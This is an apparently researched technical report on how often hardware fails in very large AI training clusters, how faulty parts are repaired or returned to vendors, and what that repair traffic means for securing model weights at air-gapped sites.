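# Hardware failures and vendor repairs in AI training clusters of 100,000 accelerators, and what they mean for isolated sites

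## How hardware faults turn into repairs at a large AI cluster

A large AI training cluster is a group of computers that work together for weeks or months on a single model. The largest hold 100,000 or more accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). At that size, something is nearly always broken. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes hardware failures as daily and sometimes hourly events. Many of these failures end with a restart, but for others a technician removes a part from the rack, sends it back to a manufacturer and installs a new one. Moving parts in and out makes it harder to seal the building against theft of the model inside.

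### What a cluster contains

The basic unit is the server (many papers call it a node), a single computer that usually holds four or eight accelerators. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, describes a cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 servers with a typical set of parts. Each server has eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and each GPU has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory in the same package as the chip. HBM holds the model's weights, its learned numbers, while the chip runs. The server also has two tebibytes of ordinary memory and eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second. Three physically separate networks carry GPU-to-GPU, storage and management traffic. Staff use the management network to reach the baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that can report temperatures or cut the power even when the server's operating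 system has crashed.

xAI's Colossus cluster has 100,000 GPUs, with one network card for each GPU and nine 400-gigabit links on every server, according to ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*. With eight GPUs to a server, that comes to 12,500 servers, 100,000 GPU network cards and 112,500 fast links, not counting links between switches. The cluster also has racks of flash storage, ordinary processor servers, switches, optical cables, power supplies and liquid-cooling equipment. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network for clusters of this size that spans several buildings, with three layers of switches in each.

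Technicians handle most of these failures by swapping a field-replaceable unit rather than repairing the failed part at the rack. This unit is the smallest part that the design lets them exchange on site, such as a drive, a network card, a power supply or a tray of accelerators. It is often much bigger than the part that failed. HBM shares a package with the accelerator, so one bad memory stack means replacing the whole accelerator, and in some designs the board or tray underneath as well.

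### Why one fault stops the whole job

Training proceeds in steps, which take about 20 seconds each in Meta's large runs. In each step, every accelerator computes its share, the accelerators exchange results over the network, and all of them update the weights before the next step begins. Engineers call this synchronous training. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures, states that a step goes no faster than its slowest required participant and stops if any required participant stops. A single accelerator that fails or slows down can therefore stop or delay the other 99,999.

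After a failure, a training job resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, the optimizer state (running statistics that shape the next update) and the current position in the training data. Meta's system writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour. In a fully synchronous job, a failure sends every accelerator back to the last checkpoint, and the job loses on average half an interval's work.

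Checkpointing also spreads copies of the weights across the building. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each accelerator first save its own slice to a drive inside the server, which is quick, and then copy it to shared storage in the background. In Meta's design, a healthy GPU also copies its state into the server's system memory, where a recovering GPU can fetch it. Pieces of the model therefore sit at various times in HBM, system memory, local drives and storage servers, all of which can fail.

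Restarting also takes time. Salpekar and colleagues found that 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds to reconnect to one another, and 98,000 took about 200 seconds. At the larger size, full recovery took up to 10 minutes, and a failure was expected every 18 minutes. They divided the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model, so that a fault would stop only one group. This cut the stall to 3 minutes but did not reduce the number of parts that break.

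### How a rare fault becomes a frequent one

Mean time between failures is the average running time between two failures of a part or a whole system. If a cluster has N identical parts, each with a mean time between failures of M hours, a part fails every M/N hours on average.

Take an invented optical module with an M of 1,000,000 hours, about 114 years. Somebody who owned one would almost certainly never see it fail. A cluster with 100,000 of them loses one every 10 hours, or 876 a year. (The figure of 114 years is a rate and not a lifespan. It describes how seldom such modules fail during normal service, and every one of them may wear out long before then.)

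Manufacturers and operators often quote the same quantity as an annualized failure rate, the share of parts that fail in a year. When M is much longer than a year, the rate is close to 8,760/M, since a year has 8,760 hours. For the invented module, the rate is about 0.88%.

Different kinds of part add up through their rates. If T is the time between failures for the whole cluster, then

1/T = N₁/M₁ + N₂/M₂ + …

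with one term for each kind of part. Suppose each of 12,500 servers also has a pump with an M of 125,000 hours. The pumps alone fail every 10 hours, and pumps and modules together produce a failure every 5. The chance of at least one failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/T). *FFTrainer* (2025), a proposal for faster recovery, puts at 91% the chance that a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs breaks down within three hours, counting GPU failures alone. By this formula that corresponds to a T of about 75 minutes.

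The M/N calculation assumes that parts fail independently and at a constant rate, and real parts do neither. Lockwood's notes on reliability list the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall with age, among the standard tools. Problems also cluster in a few machines. In Lablup's records, three of the 63 servers account for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. M/N therefore predicts a year's total fairly well but any particular week's poorly, which matters to a site that has to stock its own spares.

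### Interruptions, faults and removals

Reliability reports count at least three different things, often calling all of them "failures". An interruption is an event that stops a training job, whether or not any hardware is broken. A hardware fault is a defect or malfunction in a physical part, whether or not a job stops. A removal is a repair in which a part physically leaves the cluster. Removals matter most for a site's security, but they are the least documented of the three in published reports.

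Many interruptions involve no broken hardware. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of incidents on the company's training platform, 17.3% of which were deliberate restarts to change code or data. The symptom alone seldom shows whether hardware is at fault. Over one month, the company's largest jobs crashed 62 times because a program tried to access memory it was not permitted to use, an error that damaged HBM can cause. Engineers traced 41 of those crashes to the users' own code and 21 to the infrastructure.

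One faulty machine can also cause many interruptions. In a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors stopped training 37 times, and investigators traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong result without raising an error, caused some of them.

Not every hardware fault leads to a removal either. NVIDIA's driver logs GPU errors under numbered codes called Xids, and the company's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* assigns each code an action, such as restarting the application, resetting the GPU or contacting support. The chip can work around some damage. GPU memory has spare rows that replace bad ones, and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can also switch to a spare memory channel. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a GPU with this kind of fault qualifies for return once a substitution fails and the company's diagnostic confirms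 the failure. A substitution can fail, for instance, because one memory bank has already used eight replacement rows.

| Event | Interruption? | Hardware fault? | Removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software bug crashes the job | Yes | No | No |
| A GPU vanishes from its server and returns after a reboot | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A row of GPU memory fails and a spare row replaces it | Often | Yes | No |
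| One of several redundant power supplies dies | No | Yes | Yes |
| A GPU fails the vendor's diagnostic | Usually | Yes | Yes |

Taking a server out of service is different from removing hardware, though the two are easily confused. To save time, ByteDance's system evicts a whole group of suspect machines when it cannot quickly find the source of a fault, even though most of them may be healthy. Lablup warns that its own exclusions include machines with confirmed defects, slow machines, and machines that operators excluded as a precaution. For cloud customers, AWS's *Cluster repairs for GPU errors* promises to "replace the instance" when a reboot cannot fix a GPU. This gives the customer a different machine but leaves open what happens to the old one.

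### The repair loop

Operators everywhere follow much the same sequence of steps when they suspect a server is faulty. NVIDIA's *Break-Fix Architecture*, a reference design for cloud companies, summarizes them as "detect, triage, remediate, and validate".

Software detects faults through passive checks, which monitor error codes, temperatures and network links in the background without using the GPUs. In the procedure described in the cloud company Together AI's *Node repair*, an alert leads to a recommended repair, which either waits for the customer's approval or proceeds automatically. The system then cordons the server, so that it receives no new work, and drains it, which means ending or moving the work already there. Meanwhile, the training job restarts on a spare. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares, and Meta and ByteDance also keep standby machines. The job can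 be running again within minutes while the faulty server waits hours or days for repair, so slow repairs don't harm the training run until the spares run out.

Once the server is idle, active tests can load its GPUs fully. The long version of NVIDIA's standard data-center test takes about 30 minutes, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*. Operators then try the lightest remedy that might work. Together AI starts with a reboot, followed by a power cycle of the physical machine, a fresh software installation, and a move of the customer's work to other hardware. Most faults are transient and clear with a reboot, according to its documentation. The last step is to remove the server so that the faulty hardware can go back to the provider. A person always has to start the removal, but automation handles much of the earlier work.

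Guidance sometimes differs on how far to escalate a fault. Xid 79 means a GPU has dropped off the server's internal bus. Lablup's table prescribes a reboot, whereas *GPU Node Triage* directs staff to drain the server and report the GPU to the system vendor.

The remaining work is physical, and the operator's own technicians do most of it. CoreWeave, another GPU cloud company, says in its published interview *Ask an Engineer* that it keeps technicians at every site around the clock because some servers will always need to be returned. Which repairs technicians may do depends on the part. For its GB200 systems, NVIDIA lists power supplies, a power-management module and cache drives as parts that customers can obtain and replace in their own data center. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* refers customers to the company's support staff for components it does not cover. The server maker Lenovo's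 *GPU board (trained technician only)* restricts replacement of the board to trained technicians, who may work for the operator, the server maker or a contractor.

To send a part back, the operator needs a return merchandise authorization (RMA), the vendor's approval to return it for repair or replacement. The request usually goes to the company that sold the server. For a GPU, that company usually requires a field diagnostic, a test supplied by the chip vendor, before it will start an RMA. NVIDIA's *RMA Process*, an older guide last updated in March 2023, also recommends first checking the power cables at the rack, reseating the board, trying a known good board in its place, and trying the suspect board in another machine. These swaps take a part out of its server but not out of the cluster. In the same guide, NVIDIA asks for log files and a description of the application that was running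 when the part failed, so information leaves along with the hardware.

A repaired server must pass its tests again before it rejoins the pool. Together AI's *Health checks* prescribes active tests for this, and CoreWeave tests new servers for 24 to 48 hours before customers may use them. Some defects still get through, and CoreWeave says a faulty server can take up to a month to show a failure. The repair process then starts again.

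### Why isolate a training site

An isolated, or air-gapped, site is a facility whose computers have no connection to outside networks. The case for building one rests on the value of the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that the weights condense all the computing power, data and research that went into a model, and that a thief who has them needs little more than the computing power to run it, which the report estimates would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes an air-gapped network for training and internal use, meant to withstand state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) makes a similar proposal for buildings that run finished models, and lists restricted physical access among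 the operating constraints. Repairs still bring people and equipment in and out of an isolated site. Drives, accelerators and boards that may hold pieces of the model leave the site, along with the logs that vendors ask for. Field engineers bring in laptops and diagnostic software, and replacement parts arrive with firmware already installed. The site has to control what enters and what leaves, however often the hardware breaks.

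## Failure records from the largest training runs

Meta published one of the most detailed records of a large run after training Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days, during which the job stopped 466 times. Operators planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The job still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

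Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, HBM caused 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. The printed share for faulty GPUs is 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the counts add up to 419 while the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. The same error affects the printed total of 58.7% for all GPU problems, since those rows contain 268 interruptions, or 64%.

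Over the 54 days, unexpected stops that Meta linked to hardware came about once every four hours. Wan and colleagues cite the record as a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, but that is the average interval between all 466 stops, including planned upgrades and software bugs.

Meta also reports that the run needed significant manual intervention only three times, because software handled the other interruptions. That count covers work on the training job, and technicians may have visited the racks far more often.

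### Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues describe a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them related to hardware. Effective training time was 95% to 97%. Their table lists 678 unexpected interruptions but not the length of the run. With eight GPUs to a server, the job would have used about 4,000 servers and been interrupted 9.2 times a day, so 678 interruptions correspond to roughly ten weeks.

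The table below compares the two records. Its last two columns scale each count to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Cause | Llama 3 | 32,000-GPU job | Llama 3, scaled, per day | 32,000-GPU job, scaled, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| PCIe device | not listed | 122 (18.0%) | – | 5.2 |
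| Communication timeout | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Faulty GPU (compute) | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) | 16.7 | 2.1 |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Operating-system kernel fault | not listed | 39 (5.8%) | – | 1.7 |
| System reboot | not listed | 38 (5.6%) | – | 1.6 |
| Silent data corruption, numerical errors | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
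| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 (4.5%) | 8 (1.2%) | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| GPU system processor | 17 (4.1%) | not listed | 1.9 | – |
| Other | 26 (6.2%) | 12 (1.8%) | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Total | 419 | 678 | 47 | 29 |

GPU compute faults fell from first place to fourth. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific failure modes and "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation keeps a bad GPU from stopping the job again, but somebody may still have to repair or replace it. So the number of GPUs leaving the racks may have fallen less than the number of interruptions.

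HBM faults became the most common even though their scaled rate fell from 8.1 to 6.6 a day, because compute faults fell much further. The comparison is rough, since Meta may have classified faults differently in the two runs.

The PCIe row covers devices on the server's internal bus, which connects the processor to GPUs, drives and network cards. Some of these interruptions came from GPUs that reported bus errors, and others from a firmware bug that locked solid-state drives in read-only mode. A read-only drive is awkward for a secure site because staff cannot overwrite its data.

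Even the 78% figure involves some judgment. The rows clearly labeled as hardware add up to 65% of the 678 interruptions, or 72% if unplanned host maintenance is included. To reach 78%, Meta presumably also counted some of the timeouts, kernel faults or reboots.

### Three estimates for 100,000 GPUs

Meta's published figures give three different estimates of how often a job on 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers, would stop.

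| Basis | Arithmetic | Interruptions per day | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 × 12.5 | 29 | 50 minutes |
| Llama 3 | (419 ÷ 54) × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) | 47 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's own projection | 1,440 minutes ÷ 18 minutes | 80 | 18 minutes |

GPU compute faults account for about 15 of the 19 interruptions a day that separate the first two records, so the lower rate may be lower because the company had learned to manage that one kind of fault. An operator with a new type of accelerator might start closer to the Llama 3 rate, or above it.

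The projection of one failure every 18 minutes is harder to explain. Salpekar and colleagues attribute it to estimates from their studies in one passage and to production data in another, and they do not show the calculation. The projection implies 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, nearly three times the rate they report for the 32,000-GPU job. The rate may be higher because a cluster spread over several buildings has more long network links, because newly installed hardware often fails more, or because they counted failures differently. Their full-size test cannot be used to check the projection, because it was short and they caused the failure on purpose.

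Estimates based on an assumed part lifetime can be even less accurate. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adapting to slow networks, repeats a common calculation that a 100,000-GPU cluster will see its first link failure in under half an hour if each link between a network card and its switch lasts five years on average. That would mean about 55 link failures a day. Switches and cables caused only 36 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU record, which scales to fewer than two a day for 100,000 GPUs. Some link faults may be recorded under other headings or not interrupt a job, but five years still looks too pessimistic for the average life of a link.

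### Records from other operators

ByteDance's records come closer to a count of servers that left a job. Wan and colleagues followed two training runs on 9,600 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, or 1,200 servers. The first run had 143 incidents in three months that ended with the system evicting one or more servers. The second had 80 in one month. At these rates, 12,500 servers would have about 17 and 28 incidents a day, at or below the lowest estimate from Meta's figures.

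In 24 of the 223 incidents, the system evicted a group of suspect servers, typically eight, of which one or two were faulty. Those incidents alone would have sent around 150 healthy servers for testing. A site that treats every evicted server as a security event would investigate many healthy servers unnecessarily.

The only Blackwell figure here comes from Lablup, an infrastructure company that reported 17 failures in 55 days on its own cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. That is 4.9 failures per 1,000 servers per day, or 61 a day at 100,000 GPUs. With only 17 failures, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 36 to 98 a day. The cluster uses eight-GPU servers, so its rate may not apply to the larger Blackwell rack systems.

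Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, in more than one data center. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run "multiple times per hour", or at least 48 times a day. Google gives no total for the run, and nobody outside the company can calculate a rate per chip without the number of pods.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ordinary CPU servers that host the TPUs as the main availability problem. Each server hosts four TPUs, so a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips has 2,304 host servers. Repairs at a TPU site may therefore involve ordinary computer parts more often than a list of GPU faults would suggest.

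#### The effect of hardware age

Failure rates also change over a cluster's life. *SIGMA* (2025) describes training on newly introduced accelerators, with jobs of 1,440 to 2,048 chips. The longest run without a failure was 24 hours in March and 80 hours in July, though it dropped back to 26 hours in between. These are each month's best runs, so typical ones were shorter. If the jobs used 2,048 chips, the March and July figures correspond to about 48 and 15 failures a day on 100,000 chips.

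*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes cutting the daily hardware failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1% by addressing recurring faults. If those percentages refer to servers, a cluster of 12,500 servers would go from 250 failures a day to about 12. It also reports that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and were kept out of large runs. A repaired server may therefore need a second repair visit or never rejoin the main job.

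The trend can reverse later in a run. Wan and colleagues observed more frequent failures and slowdowns towards the end of both ByteDance runs. They attribute this partly to prolonged use of the cluster and partly to new code for training on long texts. A site that bases its staffing and spare parts on a quiet middle period could have too few of either at the start or end of a run.

#### A record sorted by part

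*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) gives an unusually specific breakdown of 184 hardware failures from training the TeleChat models on up to about 8,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in Shanghai. Optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light for the network cables, had the most failures of any named component, with 36, followed by HBM with 33. Ordinary memory and data processing units (processors that handle network traffic) had 14 each, motherboards had 5, and hard drives had 3. Another 57 failures are listed under "others".

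The failure rates in the report are harder to use. The team gives an average of four days between failures for "core cluster hardware", which would scale to only about three a day at 100,000 chips. But at that rate, the 184 failures would have taken two years. The average probably covers a narrower set of parts, or only the later part of the training, when failures were less frequent. The list is more useful for its mix of parts, which suggests that a site should expect to handle plenty of optical modules as well as accelerators.

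### Training through a failure

Meta's fault-tolerant method changes how a failure in one part of the cluster affects the rest. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on about 98,000 H100 GPUs in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. Each replica trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. At the end of each step, GPUs that hold the same slice of the model in different replicas exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how the weights should change. They add these gradients, so every replica applies the same update.

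Replicas depend on one another only for this exchange. If a GPU fails, the other replicas wait up to 60 seconds for its replica to respond, then rebuild the exchange without it. They repeat the interrupted step if necessary and continue with 11 replicas. Meanwhile, the failed replica adds a standby server and restarts.

By the time a returning replica is ready, the others have trained further, so it copies the latest state from a healthy replica while the healthy ones train the next step. It does no training in that step and contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the sum of the gradients unchanged. It can then apply the same update as the others and finish the step with identical weights.

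Ordinary synchronous recovery would stop all the GPUs for about 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves 8 minutes of work, or 44% effective training time. The new method stops everything for 3 minutes and then runs on 11 of 12 replicas for the other 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The published formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%. Only 11/12 matches both the 12 replicas and the stated result.

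Both percentages are calculated, and the 3-minute stall is based on a single test. When the team shut down a replica, the cluster stalled for about 3 minutes, then for another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. A software bug and a feature that smooths out power use each added 45 seconds to the first stall. The team has worked out fixes for both and expects them to shorten that stall to about 1.5 minutes, which would bring the total for both stalls close to 3 minutes. With the measured delays, the formula gives about 72%. The 44% is probably too high as well, because it leaves out the work that a synchronous job must redo from its last checkpoint.

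The benefit of fault tolerance depends heavily on which failure rate is right. At 47 interruptions a day, the same formula gives 67% for ordinary recovery and 88% for the new method. At 29 a day, it gives 80% and 93%. Fault tolerance is close to essential at Meta's projected rate, but more of an efficiency gain at the rate Meta recorded on 32,000 GPUs.

When a replica is missing, some training steps also use less data. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect using 256 GPUs, removing up to three replicas at a time. The models' progress fluctuated but ended up indistinguishable from that of normal training. They did not have the resources to repeat the comparison at full size.

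Google has used a similar approach in production. When part of a pod fails, Google's system drops the affected group of chips and continues at about 97% of normal speed. *Gemini 2.5* reports losing tens of seconds per interruption, compared with 10 minutes or more when the job had to wait for healthy machines. The TPUs were computing for 93.4% of the run. Jouppi and colleagues compare this with a similar measure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale.

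### Whether failures limit the size of a cluster

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that clusters could grow to millions of GPUs before failures became a serious obstacle. The research group starts from Llama 3's record, which it converts to one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. It then asks how often a job should save a checkpoint. If saving takes time c, the interval between checkpoints is t, the cluster has g GPUs and each fails at rate λ, the share of time lost is

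L = c/t + gλt/2

The first term is the time spent saving checkpoints, and the second is the work lost to failures, each of which loses half an interval on average. The total loss is smallest when t = √(2c/(gλ)). For Llama 3, with a save time of about 2.5 seconds, this gives a checkpoint every 4 minutes and a loss of 2.1%. With the same model and storage on 100,000 GPUs, the loss would be about 5%.

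Epoch AI estimates that training becomes impractical at about 70 million GPUs, the point at which saving a checkpoint takes as long as the average time between failures. Copying the checkpoint into the memory of four other GPUs takes only 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million. The estimate rises further if larger clusters train larger models.

The formula's weak point is that it has no term for restart time, although Epoch AI lists recovery among the costs of a failure. If every failure stops the whole cluster for 10 minutes, training makes no progress once failures arrive every 10 minutes. That happens at 300,000 GPUs with one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, and at 180,000 GPUs with Meta's projected failure rate, even if restarts get no slower as the cluster grows.

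Its conclusion can still hold if most of the cluster keeps working during a recovery, which Meta's test and Google's production run both suggest is feasible. In that case, failures reduce computing power somewhat and require a good deal of engineering, but they do not set a practical limit at 100,000 GPUs.

#### Less urgent repairs

An operator with 80 failures a day who adopts Meta's method must still investigate all 80, but a broken server can wait longer for repair if a spare is available to replace it. Each replica in Meta's design needs all 1,024 of its servers, so without a spare, one broken server can idle 8,192 GPUs, a twelfth of the cluster.

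Epoch AI estimates the number of spare servers needed by multiplying the failure rate by the repair time. A million-GPU cluster with 20 server failures an hour and a one-day turnaround would have an average of 480 servers out at once, under 0.4% of the total. A pool of exactly 480 spares would therefore run out about half the time. The analysis also suggests that a turnaround of several days would reduce performance by less than 1%, but by the same calculation, more than 1% of servers would be out if the turnaround exceeded about two and a half days.

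Turnaround could be longer at an isolated site. If every interruption put one server out of action for a week, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 200 (1.6%) out at any time at the lowest of the three estimates and 560 (4.5%) at the highest. This probably overstates the need for spares, since many servers recover after a reboot. Google already accepts a larger reserve in some configurations. Jouppi and colleagues describe an Ironwood pod that runs four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keeps 1,024 chips, 11% of the pod, as substitutes.

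Extra spares therefore give operators time to inspect a part before it leaves the site, or to schedule an outside engineer's visit. They also make dependence on a vendor less of a problem. On the cluster described in *SIGMA*, the main cause of delays in server repairs was the schedule of the outside company that serviced the accelerators.

### What run logs leave out

A training log records events that affect the job, so it omits faults that don't stop the job, such as the loss of a redundant power supply. Spare servers, storage systems and cooling equipment can also fail without appearing in the log. An isolated site still has to repair this equipment, and failed storage drives may hold checkpoints.

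Logs of interruptions also miss parts that slow down without failing, which engineers call gray failures. Ferrero and colleagues cite evidence that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that those caused by hardware can last considerably longer. When Meta trained Llama 3, a single slow GPU could hold back thousands of others. Its engineers built tools to find slow machines, but the table of 419 interruptions has no row for slowdowns.

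The larger gap is that Meta's tables list the cause of each interruption but not how the fault was fixed after the job restarted. An interruption listed as "GPU HBM3 Memory" could mean that a GPU switched to spare memory rows after a reset, or that a technician replaced the whole accelerator. Working out the share of faults that need a new part therefore requires repair records.

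## Field studies of whole clusters and how many faults need a new part

Few operators publish repair records. The closest substitute is a field study that follows a whole cluster for months or years, including its small jobs and the faults that never stop a large training run. These studies variously count logged errors, failed jobs, excluded servers or repair tickets, but rarely replaced parts.

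### Failure rates across whole machines

One of the longest records comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) searched 855 days of its system logs, from January 2022 to May 2024, for NVIDIA's Xid error codes. They merged repeats of an error on the same GPU if they were no more than five seconds apart. The main results cover 848 of Delta's 1,168 GPUs: 400 A40s and 448 A100s, in 206 servers. The team analyzed the other 320 separately because they were H100s still in early deployment.

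The 848 GPUs produced 63,253 errors, an average of one per server for every 67 hours of operation. Of these, 38,905 were "uncontained" memory errors, which the hardware fails to confine to the program that hit them. One broken GPU caused 99% of the uncontained errors, or about 61% of all errors. Another 18,876 came from the unit that manages memory addresses, and bugs in users' programs can also trigger these. An error count like this is a poor guide to repairs, since replacing one GPU early on would have prevented more than half of the errors.

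*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) measures how long jobs run before they fail on two Meta research clusters, which together have about 24,000 A100 GPUs. The study covers 11 months and more than 150 million GPU-hours. The GPU cloud company Nebius quotes its average times to failure in the article *Fault-tolerant training*: 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs, 1.8 hours on 16,384 and 14 minutes on 131,072. The last figure must be a projection, because 131,072 is more than five times the number of GPUs in the two clusters.

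Scaled to 100,000 GPUs, the projected 14 minutes between failures becomes 18 minutes, the interval that Salpekar and colleagues assume for a cluster of that size in Meta's later work. Their figure may therefore come from the older A100 research clusters, which would help explain why it implies nearly three times the failure rate of the company's 32,000-GPU job. The projection for 16,384 GPUs also looks pessimistic compared with Llama 3's training run, which used the same number of H100s and averaged 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions.

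Two cloud companies add figures for smaller systems. Nebius reports that a customer's cluster of 3,000 GPUs averaged 33 hours between infrastructure failures over several weeks, with a peak of 56.6 hours. *Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a typical set of 128 GPUs on Alibaba's cloud fails one to seven times a week. The table converts these records, and three from the previous section, to a common unit.

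| Record | GPU-hours per failure | Equivalent interval at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's cloud, sets of 128 GPUs | 3,100–21,500 | 2–13 minutes |
| Meta research clusters, 1,024 GPUs | 8,100 | 5 minutes |
| Meta research clusters, projection for 131,072 GPUs | 30,600 | 18 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 39,100 | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 83,500 | 50 minutes |
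| Nebius customer, 3,000 GPUs | 99,000 | 59 minutes |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 30. Different definitions of failure probably explain much of that gap, since Nebius leaves out users' own mistakes and has a commercial reason to present its cluster as reliable. The small systems at the top of the table also show why multiplying up from a small job is unreliable. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 1,024-GPU jobs, a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail every 4 minutes, not every 14.

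### How many faults end with a new part

The most useful breakdown of how operators clear failures comes from ByteDance, where Wan and colleagues examined 19 training jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each. Evicting a machine that live monitoring had flagged resolved 32.52% of failures, restarting on the same machines resolved 22.70%, and reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved 9.20%. For another 1.23%, the company's software replayed the job on small groups of machines to find the faulty one. The remaining 34% probably includes machines that the system evicted after further tests or as part of a suspect group.

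These percentages match 53, 37, 15 and 2 failures out of 163, so the sample was probably small. With 163 failures, sampling error alone means the true share fixed by a restart could be anywhere from about 17% to 30%.

He et al. give a far higher figure. They describe training a GPT-3 model on 256 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, where 73% of errors were transient and a restart would usually fix them. Restarting by hand could still take 68 minutes, including up to half an hour before the software detected that the job had hung.

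*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites both percentages to support a system that resumes training on the same hardware. The percentages differ mostly because the two companies counted different things. He et al. count every transient error. ByteDance's software tries a plain restart only after monitoring has found no faulty machine and the diagnostic tests have passed. If monitoring flags a machine, the software evicts it at once, even if a reset would have fixed it. The software also gives brief network faults time to clear by themselves, so some of the most easily fixed problems never appear in ByteDance's statistics.

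The mix of failures may also differ. In the table above, Alibaba's GPUs fail 2 to 16 times as often as Llama 3's. If hardware breaks at about the same rate in both places, most of the extra failures must be ones that a restart can fix.

Neither figure gives the share of faults that need a new part. Kim and colleagues divide failures into those that leave the hardware usable as it is and those that require "reset, repair, or replacement". The second group includes GPUs that recover after a reset as well as those that go back to the vendor, so subtracting 22.7% from 100% would greatly overstate the share that need replacement.

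He and colleagues also write that hardware faults require operators to drain a server in 37% of cases. This cannot be a share of all errors, because 73% of errors were transient and the two shares add up to more than 100%. If it means 37% of the errors that were not transient, operators had to take a server out of use for about 10% of all errors. In ByteDance's data, the share could be as high as 68%, if it includes every error that a restart or a code change did not fix. These percentages count servers removed from a job, including some that had nothing wrong with them.

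In Lablup's records, the first response to a fault is seldom a new part. Ten of the company's 17 failures came with an Xid code. The prescribed action was a GPU reset for six, a reboot for two and a program restart for two. Some of those GPUs may have needed replacing later, if the fault came back after the reset.

#### Hardware failures per month

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through failures, cites earlier work, apparently by IBM, that puts the share of nodes with a hardware failure at 2–5% a month. "Node" here more plausibly means a server than a GPU. If 2–5% of GPUs failed each month, a cluster of 100,000 would lose between 66 and 164 a day, while Meta's three estimates for all interruptions, including software bugs, range from 29 to 80 a day. If the nodes are servers, 8 to 21 of the cluster's 12,500 would fail each day.

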